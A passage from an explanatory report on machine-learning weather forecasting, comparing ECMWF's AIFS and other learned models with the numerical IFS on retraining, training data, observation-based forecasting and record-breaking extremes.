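Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026). They steered the large-scale weather in the IFS with a special version of AIFS, which they fine-tuned on analyses from either 2016–2020 or 2016–2023. In forecasts from June 2024 to February 2026, the version with the later years gave results up to 10 percent better, with the largest gains in the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere. The three extra years also made the fine-tuning set 60 percent larger, so Polichtchouk and colleagues write that they can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more representative data.

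### From a bad forecast to a better model

By 11 June, ECMWF has made an analysis for every day covered by a ten-day forecast issued on 1 June. The difference between forecast and analysis is the error, and the same analyses can serve as new training examples without anyone having to label them. ECMWF makes four analyses a day, or about 1,460 a year. Forecasts don't change the weather, so a model's past errors don't distort the data it is later trained on.

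Numerical modelers see their errors just as quickly. The difference is in what it takes to act on them.

| Step | Learned model (AIFS) | Numerical model (IFS) |
|---|---|---|
| Turn errors into a better model | Training adjusts the weights in about three days | Scientists diagnose a fault, rewrite a formula and retune the constants, which can take months or years |
| Test on one past year, with two ten-day forecasts a day | About 30 hours on one GPU | About 30 days, if each forecast takes an hour and they run one after another |

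ECMWF has released new versions of AIFS more often than it has upgraded the IFS. ECMWF's *Integrated Forecasting System* lists IFS upgrades in June 2023, November 2024 and May 2026, about 16 and 18 months apart. AIFS Single went into regular service in February 2025, and new versions followed in August 2025 and May 2026, after about 6 and 9 months. According to Sleigh (2026) in *ECMWF Updates*, version 3 is due in the last quarter of 2026, while the next scientific upgrade of the IFS has no fixed date because it depends on a new supercomputer.

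Testing and release take up much of the time needed to upgrade a numerical model. *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* (Chevallier, Clare and Lang, 2026) gives the timeline for the latest upgrade. ECMWF declared Cycle 50r1 ready in September 2025 and began running a release candidate for users to try in February 2026. It planned to launch the upgrade in April but did so on 12 May, eight months after the science was finished. The upgrade improved most surface weather forecasts by 1 to 4 percent in the unperturbed run, but the ensemble's wind and rain forecasts got 1 to 3 percent worse.

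The learned model also takes in new data much more slowly in practice than its three days of training suggest. When AIFS Single 1.1 came out in August 2025, its newest training data were more than two and a half years old. The ensemble version released in May 2026 had data up to the end of 2024, a delay of about 16 months. These delays arise partly because developers need recent weather that the model hasn't trained on to test it fairly, and ECMWF tested version 1.1 on 2023. Developers could retrain on all the data once the design is settled, but they would then have to wait months for enough new weather to test the final version.

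Some faults in a learned model also need a person to diagnose them and change the model's form, much as in a numerical model. Early versions of AIFS sometimes forecast negative rainfall and gave too much drizzle. ECMWF's scientists added a final stage to the network that turns negative values into zero during training. When they retrained version 1.1 without this stage, its rain forecasts were about as good as the old version's, so the newer data had done little to improve them.

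### When a better analysis makes forecasts worse

Cycle 50r1 included a new ocean and sea-ice model and closer links between ocean and atmosphere in the data assimilation. This made the analysis more accurate, and the IFS forecasts that started from it improved. Learned models had trained on the old analyses, and some of their forecasts got worse.

In *Farewell to the external AI models*, Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026) tested this before the upgrade by starting several models from the new analysis for two months in early 2026. GraphCast, Aurora and AIFS 1.1 all lost accuracy, while Pangu-Weather and Nvidia's FourCastNet were about as good as before. Only the models that lost accuracy had been fine-tuned. Fine-tuning had made them more accurate, but also dependent on the details of one version of the analysis. GraphCast's forecasts, for instance, became too cold over northeastern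 Europe and Russia, possibly because of the new treatment of sea ice.

Clare and colleagues report that the new analysis raised the temperature errors of the first version of AIFS by up to 20 percent near the ground. To fix this, ECMWF had only five months of analyses from early versions of Cycle 50r1 (mid-May to September 2024, and December 2024). Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, first tried a final round of fine-tuning on those months alone. Depending on the size of the weight updates, the network either overfitted or failed to learn the new conditions. Mixing the five months with several years of older analyses worked better, and ECMWF used this approach for version 2.

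Version 2 beats version 1.1 when both start from the new analysis, but its Arctic temperature errors are up to 30 percent larger than those of version 1.1 started from the old analysis. The scoring may explain part of this, because each model's forecasts were compared with its own analysis, and the new analysis represents snow on sea ice differently. The larger errors are less evident when the forecasts are compared with observations. The five months of data also included only one month of Arctic winter, and Chantry and colleagues expect more data to help.

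ECMWF therefore had to launch the IFS upgrade and AIFS version 2 on the same day. Sleigh thinks future IFS upgrades will very probably also need a new AIFS. Developers can update the learned model between IFS upgrades, but an IFS upgrade can force them to retrain it whether or not they are ready. By then, ECMWF had also decided to stop running GraphCast and the other outside models, calling them increasingly out of date.

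Two possible alternatives to retraining leave the trained model unchanged. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the starting state to look more like the model's training data. *Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate* (2026) describes a system that keeps correcting a frozen copy of Aurora as new errors come in. In a chronological test over 54 years, the frozen model's errors were larger when the climate had shifted more, and the corrections also helped more.

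A model can also fall behind because the model it is compared with improves. ECMWF upgraded HRES several times between 2018 and 2021, so a version of GraphCast trained only on data through 2017 was compared with a better HRES each year.

### Why scores from training years can't show that a model has stayed good

Running a model on many years of weather can show whether its errors grow over time. Sudharsan, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *UT-GraphCast Hindcast Dataset (1979–2024)*, ran GraphCast on every day from 1979 to 2024. They found no significant trend in the error of its two-day forecasts of 500 hPa height and concluded that its skill had remained robust.

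GraphCast had trained on 41 of the 46 years, those up to 2019, so good scores in those years show mainly that the training worked. Even for a network as small as GraphCast, scores in Subich's ERA5 run were clearly higher in the training years than in the years after.

Only 2020 to 2024 could serve as a test, and possibly not all of those years. Sudharsan and colleagues say they used the operational version of GraphCast. According to Subich, DeepMind had also fine-tuned that version on ECMWF's analyses for 2016 to 2021. That would leave only 2022 to 2024, too few years to distinguish a slow decline from ordinary variation in how hard each year is to forecast. Sudharsan and colleagues warn that the model may become outdated and suggest retraining it on newer data.

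## Can learned models do without the data that numerical models make?

Learned models need analyses for training and for starting each forecast, and so far these have come almost entirely from numerical models. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Direct Observation Prediction*, write that AIFS still has a "hard dependency" on ECMWF's data assimilation.

### How ECMWF makes a reanalysis

ECMWF made ERA5 with Cycle 41r2, a version of the IFS from 2016. The system works through past decades with the same cycle of short forecasts and corrections that produces today's analyses. Each analysis depends on the one before it, so ECMWF splits a long record into several periods and processes them at the same time.

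According to *Learning from nature* (2025), the numerical model used in a reanalysis fills the gaps between observations using physical relationships between variables and the structure of weather systems, and a network trained on the reanalysis learns those relationships too. A reanalysis is also much easier to train on than raw observations because it has a value for every variable at every point, while the raw record has gaps, faulty readings and a changing set of instruments.

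A network trained on ERA5 also inherits the limits of the numerical system that produced it. ERA5's grid points are 31 kilometers apart, so the network can't learn how individual thunderstorms develop. ERA5 used less than 5 percent of the available observations, according to a presentation by Boucher and colleagues. Some satellite measurements, such as infrared radiation from cloudy areas and reflected visible light, are so hard to relate to the model's variables that global numerical systems can't yet use them, according to ECMWF's newsletter. Rasp and colleagues add that analyses have known biases in rainfall and surface temperature, and that centers make global analyses only every six hours and need about three hours to produce and publish each one, so the latest available analysis is always 6 to 12 hours out of date.

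### How a network can beat the model behind its data

A network that trains on a numerical model's analyses can still forecast better than that model, because the analyses contain corrections from observations that the model's forecasts lack. In the earlier example of the town, the short forecast supplies 0.2 of each analysis and the thermometer 0.8. If a faulty formula in the numerical model cools the town by 1 degree too much every six hours, the cycle of forecasts and corrections eventually settles, with each six-hour forecast 1.25 degrees too cold and each analysis 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.25 degrees too cold.

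A one-day forecast takes four six-hour steps with no thermometer readings to correct it. If the numerical model's errors simply add up, the 0.25-degree error in the starting analysis and the formula's 1 degree of false cooling per step make the forecast 0.25 + 4 × 1 = 4.25 degrees too cold. The network trains on analyses that are all 0.25 degrees too cold, so the change from one analysis to the next doesn't include the false cooling. Its one-day forecast is only 0.25 degrees too cold.

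Without the thermometer, each analysis would be the same as the short forecast, and the network would learn the false cooling as if it were real weather. A network can therefore correct the numerical model's faults only where observations are good enough to reveal them. Rainfall is a weak point because ERA5 takes it from the model's short forecasts. It depends heavily on the model's formulas for clouds and showers, and a network trained on it learns many of their errors.

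A network that starts from the analysis also starts with its errors. Boucher and colleagues cite an estimate by the meteorologist George Craig that better models could extend forecasts by one to two days and better starting states by four to five. Models trained on reanalysis address only the smaller gain. Boucher and colleagues note that these models have reached about the same skill with many different designs. This would be expected if the shared data were limiting them, though the designs also have a lot in common.

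ECMWF also tested how AIFS and the IFS respond to a worse starting state by withholding some kinds of observations from the analysis. AIFS forecasts tended to lose more accuracy than IFS forecasts, and in the tropics their percentage increase in error could be twice that of the IFS. AIFS still remained more accurate than the IFS.

### A better reanalysis

A new reanalysis could reduce these inherited errors in every past year at once. ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) lists the main changes from ERA5.

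| | ERA5 | ERA6 |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the IFS | Cycle 41r2 | Cycle 49r2 |
| Grid spacing, atmosphere and land | 31 km | 14 km |
| Grid spacing, ocean waves | 40 km | 14 km |
| Ocean model | None | 75 levels, with sea ice |
| Period | 1940 onward | At least 1950 onward |

The cube rule implies that the finer grid takes about 11 times as much computing per forecast, which helps explain why production is slow. ECMWF expects to publish the first part, covering 2007 onward, in late 2027. Until then, nobody can measure how much a learned model gains from the new data.

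The gain could be largest for models with fine grids. Google trained WeatherNext 3 at its finest grid spacing, about 11 kilometers, only on ECMWF analyses from 2016 onward, because ERA5 is too coarse. The first part of ERA6 will offer about 20 years of data at nearly that spacing.

Learned models trained on ERA6 will benefit from nearly a decade of improvements in the IFS and its data assimilation. They will still need fine-tuning, because ECMWF's daily analyses already come from a newer version of the IFS, Cycle 50r1. ERA6 will also still leave out observations that data assimilation can't use.

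### Simulated weather

A numerical model can also produce training data without observations. Developers can simulate centuries of weather with a climate model and train a network on the output, as Miloshevich and colleagues did for French heatwaves.

Microsoft trained Aurora on more than a million hours of data from ERA5, weather centers' analyses and forecasts, and climate simulations. That is about 114 years, but many of the data sets cover the same decades. In Microsoft's tests, adding climate simulations to ERA5 reduced the errors of six-hour forecasts for nearly all variables. This fits the *ClimateLearn* result that simulated weather was at least as useful for training as ERA5.

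Simulations can help because most of what a network has to learn, such as how fronts move and lows deepen, is much the same in a good climate model as in the atmosphere. Errors in a simulation are a bigger problem than errors in a reanalysis, because no observations correct the simulation. In the example of the town, a simulation would include the full false cooling. Developers can train on simulations first and then fine-tune on analyses, so that the final adjustments to the weights come from the data closest to the real weather.

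Climate emulators are neural networks trained to reproduce a climate model. Their main advantage is speed, since they can run long simulations with far less computing. An emulator trained only on a climate model's output has no information it could use to correct the model's faults.

As with a longer real record, the extra data probably matter most for very large networks and for rare events.

### Forecasting straight from observations

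ECMWF is also testing a way to do without the numerical model altogether. The project, called AI-DOP (artificial intelligence direct observation prediction), trains a network to predict future observations from past ones. It uses no reanalysis in training and no analysis to start a forecast.

Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026), in *AI-DOP*, describe GraphDOP, the version that ECMWF developed first. It works in three stages:

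1. An encoder takes all the observations from a 12-hour window and assigns each one to the nearest point of an internal grid, with points about 100 kilometers apart. Each point holds 1,024 numbers that have no fixed meaning, such as temperature or wind.
2. A processor advances these numbers through the next 12 hours.
3. A decoder calculates what each instrument should measure at the places and times of the real observations in those 12 hours.

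Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and real measurements. To predict them well, the network has to learn how the weather moves and how it affects each instrument. In places with both satellite and balloon measurements, for example, it can learn how the radiation measured by the satellite relates to the wind. It can then estimate the wind over an ocean where only satellite measurements exist. For a global forecast, developers have the decoder calculate temperature or wind at every point of a regular grid.

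Data from a satellite instrument can keep benefiting a model like AI-DOP after the instrument stops working. ECMWF (2025) trained one version without data from AMSU-A, a microwave instrument on the satellite Metop-A, and another with it. It compared their forecasts for a period with no data from the instrument and concluded that past observations remain valuable. In a numerical system, an observation's benefit to the analysis mostly fades within days. If the result holds for other instruments, AI-DOP is a particularly clear example of a model that can use historical data in a way that a numerical model can't.

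In forecasts for June 2022, Boucher and colleagues compared GraphDOP with the IFS on the same grid spacing and scored both against observations:

| Forecast, Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics | Result |
|---|---|
| Temperature two meters above the ground | GraphDOP starts with an error of 1.8 degrees, against 2.4 for the IFS, and stays ahead until day 4 |
| Wind ten meters above the ground | GraphDOP ahead to day 10 |
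| Temperature, wind and pressure patterns higher up | About equal for the first 24 to 36 hours, then the IFS is ahead |

The surface results probably overstate GraphDOP's forecasting skill. GraphDOP trained on station reports, so it could learn the typical difference between a station and its surroundings. Weather services routinely correct numerical forecasts for that difference with model output statistics (MOS), so a fairer test would compare GraphDOP with a corrected IFS. Errors were also larger in winter months, which Boucher and colleagues suspect is partly because of a lack of snow observations.

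The upper-air results better show how well the network has learned to predict changes in the weather, and its upper-air errors grow faster than those of the IFS. The network probably trails the best systems by more, because AIFS beats the IFS on several measures.

### The real-time trials

The current version of AI-DOP is an AIFS network that trains only on observations arranged on a grid. Rivera (2026), a former meteorologist at Spain's weather service, reports in *Predecir el tiempo directamente desde las observaciones* that ECMWF trained a version with 100-kilometer spacing on about 40 years of observations. Over a year of forecasts from 2021 to 2022, it was competitive with the IFS on several measures, near the ground and higher up, and did especially well in the tropics. Rivera notes that the comparison used the IFS of that time, which ECMWF has since upgraded several times.

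ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes the real-time prototype that ECMWF presented in November 2026. For each forecast, the network processes the latest 30 hours of observations in five six-hour windows. The inputs, only a limited part of the available observations, come from microwave and infrared satellite instruments, satellite measurements of wind over the sea, weather stations, ships, buoys, balloons and aircraft. ECMWF runs one version with 100-kilometer spacing and another with 30-kilometer spacing every day. Both produce a forecast within minutes of receiving the latest observations, and ECMWF sees no fundamental obstacle to producing a new one every half hour.

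Rivera reports that, in one early case, the prototype predicted Storm Boelo of 24 and 25 October well three days ahead, but adds that a single storm is no substitute for systematic testing.

The trials also exposed AI-DOP to bad readings that careful preparation had kept out of the historical data. Some buoys reported pressures that were far too low, and the forecasts contained small storms that didn't exist. ECMWF fixed this by comparing new observations with AI-DOP's previous forecast and rejecting those that differed too much. Numerical centers have long checked observations against a short forecast in a similar way.

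The prototype resembles data assimilation in another way. *Why we should condition denoising diffusion generative models* (2026) describes how modern systems of this kind go through "warm-up" cycles, in which the network estimates the full state and uses that estimate to produce the next one. AI-DOP removes the numerical model, but it still has to combine a previous estimate with new observations. Unlike traditional data assimilation, it learns how to do this from past data.

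### Adding observations to analyses

Google took a less radical approach with WeatherNext 3, which still starts from ECMWF's data but adds observations to both its inputs and its training targets.

The added inputs are infrared and visible images from geostationary satellites, which stay above the same place on the equator. For a forecast made at 14:00 UTC, the latest analysis is from 06:00, so WeatherNext 3 takes the IFS's two-hour forecast for 08:00 as its latest full state of the weather and adds hourly satellite images from 08:00 to 13:00. It can therefore start a new forecast every hour instead of every six. Rasp and colleagues compared the hourly forecasts with those of an identical model that started only every six hours. The hourly forecasts gained two to three hours of lead time for rain, about as much as expected from the fresher data.

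For training, Google used several kinds of data beyond analyses:

- Temperature and humidity reports from airport stations, denser regional networks, ships and buoys.
- Hourly rainfall estimates from satellites, including NASA's IMERG and PARDIG, a set that Google made for the purpose.
- Records of the position, strength and size of tropical cyclones.

To make the PARDIG rainfall estimates, Google trained a separate network to estimate what a rain radar in space would measure. The radar sees only a narrow strip of the Earth at a time, so the network fills in the rest from other satellite data and from ERA5 or ECMWF analyses. Google opened the rainfall estimates and its satellite images to other developers with Google DeepMind's *PARDIG & SatWeave* (2026).

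Training on station observations improved WeatherNext 3's temperature forecasts. At short lead times, the model's error at airport stations that Google had kept out of training was up to 30 percent lower than WeatherNext 2's and up to 40 percent lower than that of ECMWF's numerical ensemble. The station forecasts were also better than the same network's forecasts on its analysis grid, so the gain didn't come only from a larger network. Part of the gain is the kind of local correction that MOS has made since the 1960s, but WeatherNext 3 can make it anywhere on Earth without a separate equation for each station.

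The size of the rainfall gains depends on the data used to check the forecasts. At short lead times, the model's error was lower than that of the same two systems by up to 60 percent against IMERG, 30 percent against US radar estimates and 10 percent against rain gauges. Google trained the model on IMERG, so the first figure is the least reliable. Gauges measure rain directly and weren't part of the training, although they miss much of the rain that falls between them.

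Higher in the atmosphere, WeatherNext 3 was about 5 percent better than WeatherNext 2, equivalent to about six hours of lead time. The larger gains for humidity suggest that the satellite images helped. But Google also enlarged the network and extended its ERA5 training data back from 1979 to 1959, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the observations.

Google filled gaps in the station data with data from numerical models. Early versions had strong biases in places with few stations, such as the Andes, the Himalayas and some polar seas. Google fixed most of these biases by adding 2,000 artificial stations an hour at random locations, with values from ERA5 or the IFS. It also removed real reports whose temperatures differed from ERA5's by more than 5 °C.

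### Rival and supplier

A numerical model needs to be accurate for only a few hours at a time to supply learned models with analyses, because data assimilation uses short forecasts. To compete with learned models, it has to make good forecasts for ten days or more. ECMWF could in principle stop issuing the IFS's ten-day forecasts and still run the IFS to make analyses for AIFS.

AI-DOP could eventually replace numerical models as a source of data too, and its results near the ground show that a network can learn a great deal without any analyses. It would first have to close the gap higher up, where errors in the large-scale pattern put forecast storms in the wrong place. It would also have to cope with satellites that fail or change. Rivera reports that losing large groups of observations can make its forecasts worse. WeatherNext 3 is the more practical model for now, but it still needs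 the IFS for its starting states, most of its training data and its checks on faulty observations. If ECMWF stopped improving the IFS, the learned models that start from its analyses would lose one of their main sources of progress.

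## What happens when the weather has no precedent in the record?

Weather without precedent in the training data is a hard test for a learned model. During a 2021 heatwave in the northwestern United States and Canada, for example, temperatures beat local records by up to 5 °C (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*).

Suppose that in a town's 40-year record, mornings of 10 °C were followed by afternoons of 20, mornings of 15 by afternoons of 25, and so on, up to a hottest morning of 25 and afternoon of 35. For a morning of 18, a forecaster can estimate 28 from the cases on either side. This is interpolation, and most sensible methods will give about the same answer. A morning of 30 is hotter than any in the record, so the forecaster has to extrapolate. Averaging the most similar past days can't give more than 35, while a straight line through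 the cases gives 40. Both methods work well within the record, so the forecaster can't tell from past days which one to trust beyond it.

Numerical models can help here because they apply physical equations in every grid cell, and those equations don't depend on how hot it has been before. For example, it takes about 1,000 joules to warm a kilogram of air by one degree, whether the air starts at 20 °C or 40 °C. If the sun usually supplies enough heat for 10 degrees of warming, a 30 °C morning should lead to a 40 °C afternoon.

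But the forecast temperature also depends on how much of the sun's energy heats the air and how much evaporates water from the soil. A numerical model calculates this split with a parameterization, a simplified formula whose constants are tuned on past weather. If the soil becomes drier than in any season used for tuning, the numerical model is extrapolating too. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* that parameterizations that work well in most conditions may do worse in extremes. This may be why IFS forecasts were up to 5 °C too low in the French heatwave of June 2026. Still, only a few uncertain formulas in a numerical model have to extrapolate, whereas almost all of a learned model does.

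### Records in heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (*Science Advances*, 2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues defined records using ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. They took the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind for each calendar month at every land point outside Antarctica. Any value beyond these at midnight or noon UTC in the test years, 2018 and 2020, counted as a record. Because each month had its own thresholds, an unusually mild January night could be a heat record.

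The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Heat records outnumbered cold records by about five to one, which fits a warming climate. Even so, only about one in 1,100 of all cases was a heat record.

Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, a learned model from a team in Shanghai. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models forecast wind better. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at nearly every lead time. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and shrank beyond day five. The results for 2018 were similar.

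The learned models forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. They forecast heat records too cool and cold records too warm, as if their forecasts for each place had a soft limit near the most extreme value in the training data. The numerical model HRES made about the same error on cold records whatever the margin, and it underestimated heat and wind records only mildly.

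*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) estimates that models trained only on ERA5 missed up to 28 percent of the margin by which heat records were broken, and about 34 to 56 percent of the margin for cold records. At 28 percent, if a heat record is broken by 5 degrees, the forecast is 1.4 degrees too cool. AIFS missed only about 0.1 percent on heat. The paper attributes AIFS's smaller error to more varied training data, but it compared only a handful of models, and they differ in other ways.

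Lam and colleagues had found that GraphCast was better than HRES at identifying the hottest 2 percent of cases five and ten days ahead. This is consistent with the results on records, because the hottest 2 percent is about seven days a year at any one place. A 39-year training set therefore contains nearly 300 such days, but no day hotter than its own record. In the 73 studies that Messori and colleagues reviewed, learned models were generally competitive on extremes like those in the training data. Only a handful of the studies looked at record-breaking events, and numerical models did better in most of those.

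Results for individual events are less clear-cut. In the 2021 heatwave, HRES had smaller errors than GraphCast and Pangu-Weather at short lead times, unlike in ordinary summers, but it forecast the sharp temperature drop afterwards less accurately. In December 2022, a cold front crossing the US High Plains lowered temperatures by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, learned models forecast the front's timing and location better than the operational numerical models, which moved it too slowly. But the learned models made the front much too weak. One suggested explanation for their better timing is that they moved the front at the typical speed of past fronts, which happened to be about right.

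### Averages rarely break records

Training a model on squared error teaches it to predict the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES calculates one possible outcome. This makes their comparison on record-breaking weather harder to interpret.

Suppose a town's temperature typically strays 4 degrees from normal, and a raw forecast has a random error of about 2 degrees but is neither too warm nor too cold on average. Part of any large forecast departure from normal is probably error, so shrinking every forecast departure to 80 percent of its size minimizes squared error. This reduces the typical error over all days from 2 degrees to about 1.8. But on a day that is really 15 degrees above normal, the raw forecast will be right on average, while the shrunken forecast will be about 12 above normal, or 3 degrees too low. The shrunken forecast contains the same information as the raw one and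 does better overall, but it does worse on records. Its shortfall also grows in proportion to the departure, much like the errors that Zhang and colleagues found.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, found this effect within ECMWF's own system. On record days in 2022, HRES forecast higher temperatures than the average of ECMWF's numerical ensemble in more than 80 percent of cases, and its error was much smaller. Since both used essentially the same physics, a smaller error on record days doesn't prove that a model extrapolates better.

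They argue that the fair comparison is between ensembles, which give probabilities for both kinds of model. Their test covered heat over land in 2022, with records again defined by ERA5 for 1979 to 2017. One measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between an event's forecast probability and its outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't.

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead |
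|---|---|---|
| ECMWF numerical ensemble | 39–45 percent | Reference |
| The same, after statistical correction | 9–16 percent | 14 percent |
| GenCast, operational version | 11–21 percent | 21 percent |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17 percent | 24 percent |

For record-breaking temperatures, each learned ensemble's average forecast was off by 1.4 to 2.9 degrees, depending on lead time, compared with 2.8 to 4.1 degrees for the uncorrected numerical ensemble. On 19 July 2022, London was hotter than any member of the numerical ensemble had forecast even 12 hours earlier. Statistical correction of the kind Gneiting developed from model output statistics removed much of the numerical ensemble's disadvantage, so part of the problem was a consistent bias and too little spread among its members.

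These results depend on which data set is treated as the truth. ERA5 had 622,799 heat records in 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The scores in the table use the operational analysis. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 instead, the numerical ensemble gave better probabilities for records three days ahead. They also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, where the learned ensembles again did better, missing 50 to 52 percent of records entirely, compared with 62 to 63 percent for the numerical ensemble.

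The test covers a single year and a single variable, and ECMWF has since moved its ensemble to a finer grid. Some of the records may not have been new to the learned models, because developers fine-tuned the models on ECMWF analyses from after 2017.

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) re-examined the single forecasts of 2020 in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. They converted each model's forecasts into probabilities using what had happened when that model forecast similar values. If a model tends to forecast 36 °C on days that reach 40 °C, this corrects for it. After this conversion, GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, even at record thresholds. However, the study used the same year of data for the conversion and the scoring, and its coarse grid gave less weight to local extremes.

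The shrinking of forecasts toward the average can't easily explain all of Zhang and colleagues' results. It should matter least in the first days, when there is little uncertainty, but HRES had its largest lead then. Lack of precedent can't be the whole explanation either, because they also tested the operational GraphCast, which DeepMind had fine-tuned on data from 2016 to 2021. Its training data included the test year, and it still did worse than HRES on record-breaking events. Both problems probably contribute.

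### Training without the strongest cyclones

A more direct test of extrapolation is to remove strong events from the training data and see how the model performs. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with tropical cyclones in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centers. Sun and colleagues used this to remove strong cyclones from the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015, excluding every global map with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the maps and roughly all cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-step scale. They trained Nvidia's FourCastNet on the remaining maps. For comparison, they trained one version on all the data and another with a random quarter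 of the maps removed but every strong cyclone kept. They trained each version five times from different random starting weights.

The test storms were 20 category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The versions trained on all the data and on all but a random quarter of it both forecast the storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all their forecasts reached category 5 pressure, below 970 hPa, about a day late. The version trained without strong cyclones forecast that Lee would weaken at first and then keep its pressure above 980 hPa for five days. Across the 20 storms, its forecasts barely went below 980 hPa. When it started from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it forecast weakening.

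Training on strong cyclones from other oceans helped the model forecast strong cyclones in an ocean where it had seen none. Sun and colleagues trained two more versions, one on data without strong western Pacific cyclones and one on data without strong North Atlantic cyclones. Each forecast that storms in the missing ocean would intensify, often to pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the version trained without that ocean's strong cyclones did about as well as the one trained on all the data.

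The training data still contained many winter storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help. Those storms get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released when water vapor condenses. The two kinds of storm also differ in how their winds relate to their pressure.

The problem did not show up in the usual scores, because all three versions had about the same skill on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of the strong ones. FourCastNet is an early learned model, so newer ones may do better, and the experiment covers only one kind of extreme. The result is still strong evidence, because the versions differed only in their training data.

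### Dubai borrows from elsewhere

A storm can break every local record and still resemble storms elsewhere in a model's global training data. In April 2024, a 100-by-100-kilometer area around Dubai received 60 millimeters of rain in 12 hours, according to ERA5. The most in the training data for that area was 33 millimeters. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* that GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 millimeters five days ahead, while FuXi forecast less than 33. ECMWF's numerical model also forecast the storm well.

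The training data contained heavier rain from similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. To test whether GraphCast depended on those storms, the team fine-tuned it on data that capped their rain at 30 millimeters in 12 hours and left Dubai's own data unchanged. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 millimeters, although it still forecast the winds and pressure correctly. The drop isn't surprising, because the capped data taught the network that storms of this type don't rain harder than that, but it does show that GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai depended on what it learned from other places.

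A model can underestimate extreme rain even when its training data includes a heavier storm. For five of the heaviest rainstorms of this type in 2020 to 2023, which brought 90 to 100 millimeters in 12 hours, GraphCast forecast only 30 to 60 millimeters five days ahead, although its training data included a storm with 126 millimeters. Part of the reason is probably that training on squared error smooths forecasts, which spreads out small areas of intense rain.

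### Forecasts in a warmer climate

Climate change could make the whole state of the atmosphere unfamiliar, not just a single event. In *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024) started ten-day forecasts with AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather on every day of 1955, 2023 and a simulated 2049. Compared with 2023, 1955 was about 1.4 degrees colder and the simulated 2049 was about 1.5 degrees warmer.

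The forecasts were skillful in all three climates, and the temperature errors in 2049 were about as large as those in 2023. This suggests that a network mostly learns how weather changes from one state to the next, which is much the same in a slightly warmer world. But the models drifted toward the climate of their training years. Over ten days in 2049, AIFS cooled by 0.4 degrees and Pangu-Weather by 0.7. Pangu-Weather also cools by about 0.3 degrees over ten days in today's climate, so only part of its drift comes from the warmer start. GraphCast's global average stayed steady because its cooling over land offset its warming over the tropical oceans. In 1955, AIFS and GraphCast warmed by 0.3 degrees over ten days.

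Part of the drift probably occurs because the inputs don't include sea ice, since all three models cooled an area near Antarctica where the simulated ice had melted. The test may also make AIFS and GraphCast look better than they are, because a version of the IFS produced the 2049 weather and both models had been fine-tuned on IFS analyses.

Today's forecasts already show some of this. Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, found that FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather forecast northern winters over land that were too cold, with temperatures like those of 15 to 20 years earlier. Longer simulations magnify such faults. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) gave learned models the observed sea temperatures for 1979 to 2024 and had them simulate the atmosphere. The models reproduced the past climate about as well as a conventional model,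 but some underestimated its warming, and their results diverged in tests outside the training conditions.

### Would more history help?

In a steady climate, the chance that the next year beats the highest value of the previous *n* years is

1 / (*n* + 1)

because each of the *n* + 1 years is equally likely to hold the maximum. After 39 years, the chance is 1 in 40 for any one place and month. After 78 years, it is 1 in 79. Doubling the record would therefore halve the number of new records but never end them. In a warming climate, the gain for heat is smaller, since the years before 1979 were mostly cooler and would seldom raise the old maximum. They could help more with cold records.

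Data from other places can partly make up for a short record. If a type of storm has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of striking a particular place, a 40-year record there probably won't contain one. Across 100 similar places with independent weather, the same 40 years will contain about four. This is how GraphCast could forecast the rain in Dubai, but data from other places doesn't help with an event stronger than any of its kind recorded anywhere. Miloshevich and colleagues' heatwave forecasts were still improving after 7,200 simulated years of data, which suggests that a few more decades would make little difference to the rarest events.

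Recent years are more useful for forecasting heat because they include the newest records. Once a developer retrains a model on data that include 2020, that year's heat records are no longer unprecedented for it. The next record may still be hotter, so developers have to keep retraining or correcting the model. *Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate* corrects a frozen Aurora model by combining a memory of each region's persistent errors with adjustments that depend on the current weather.

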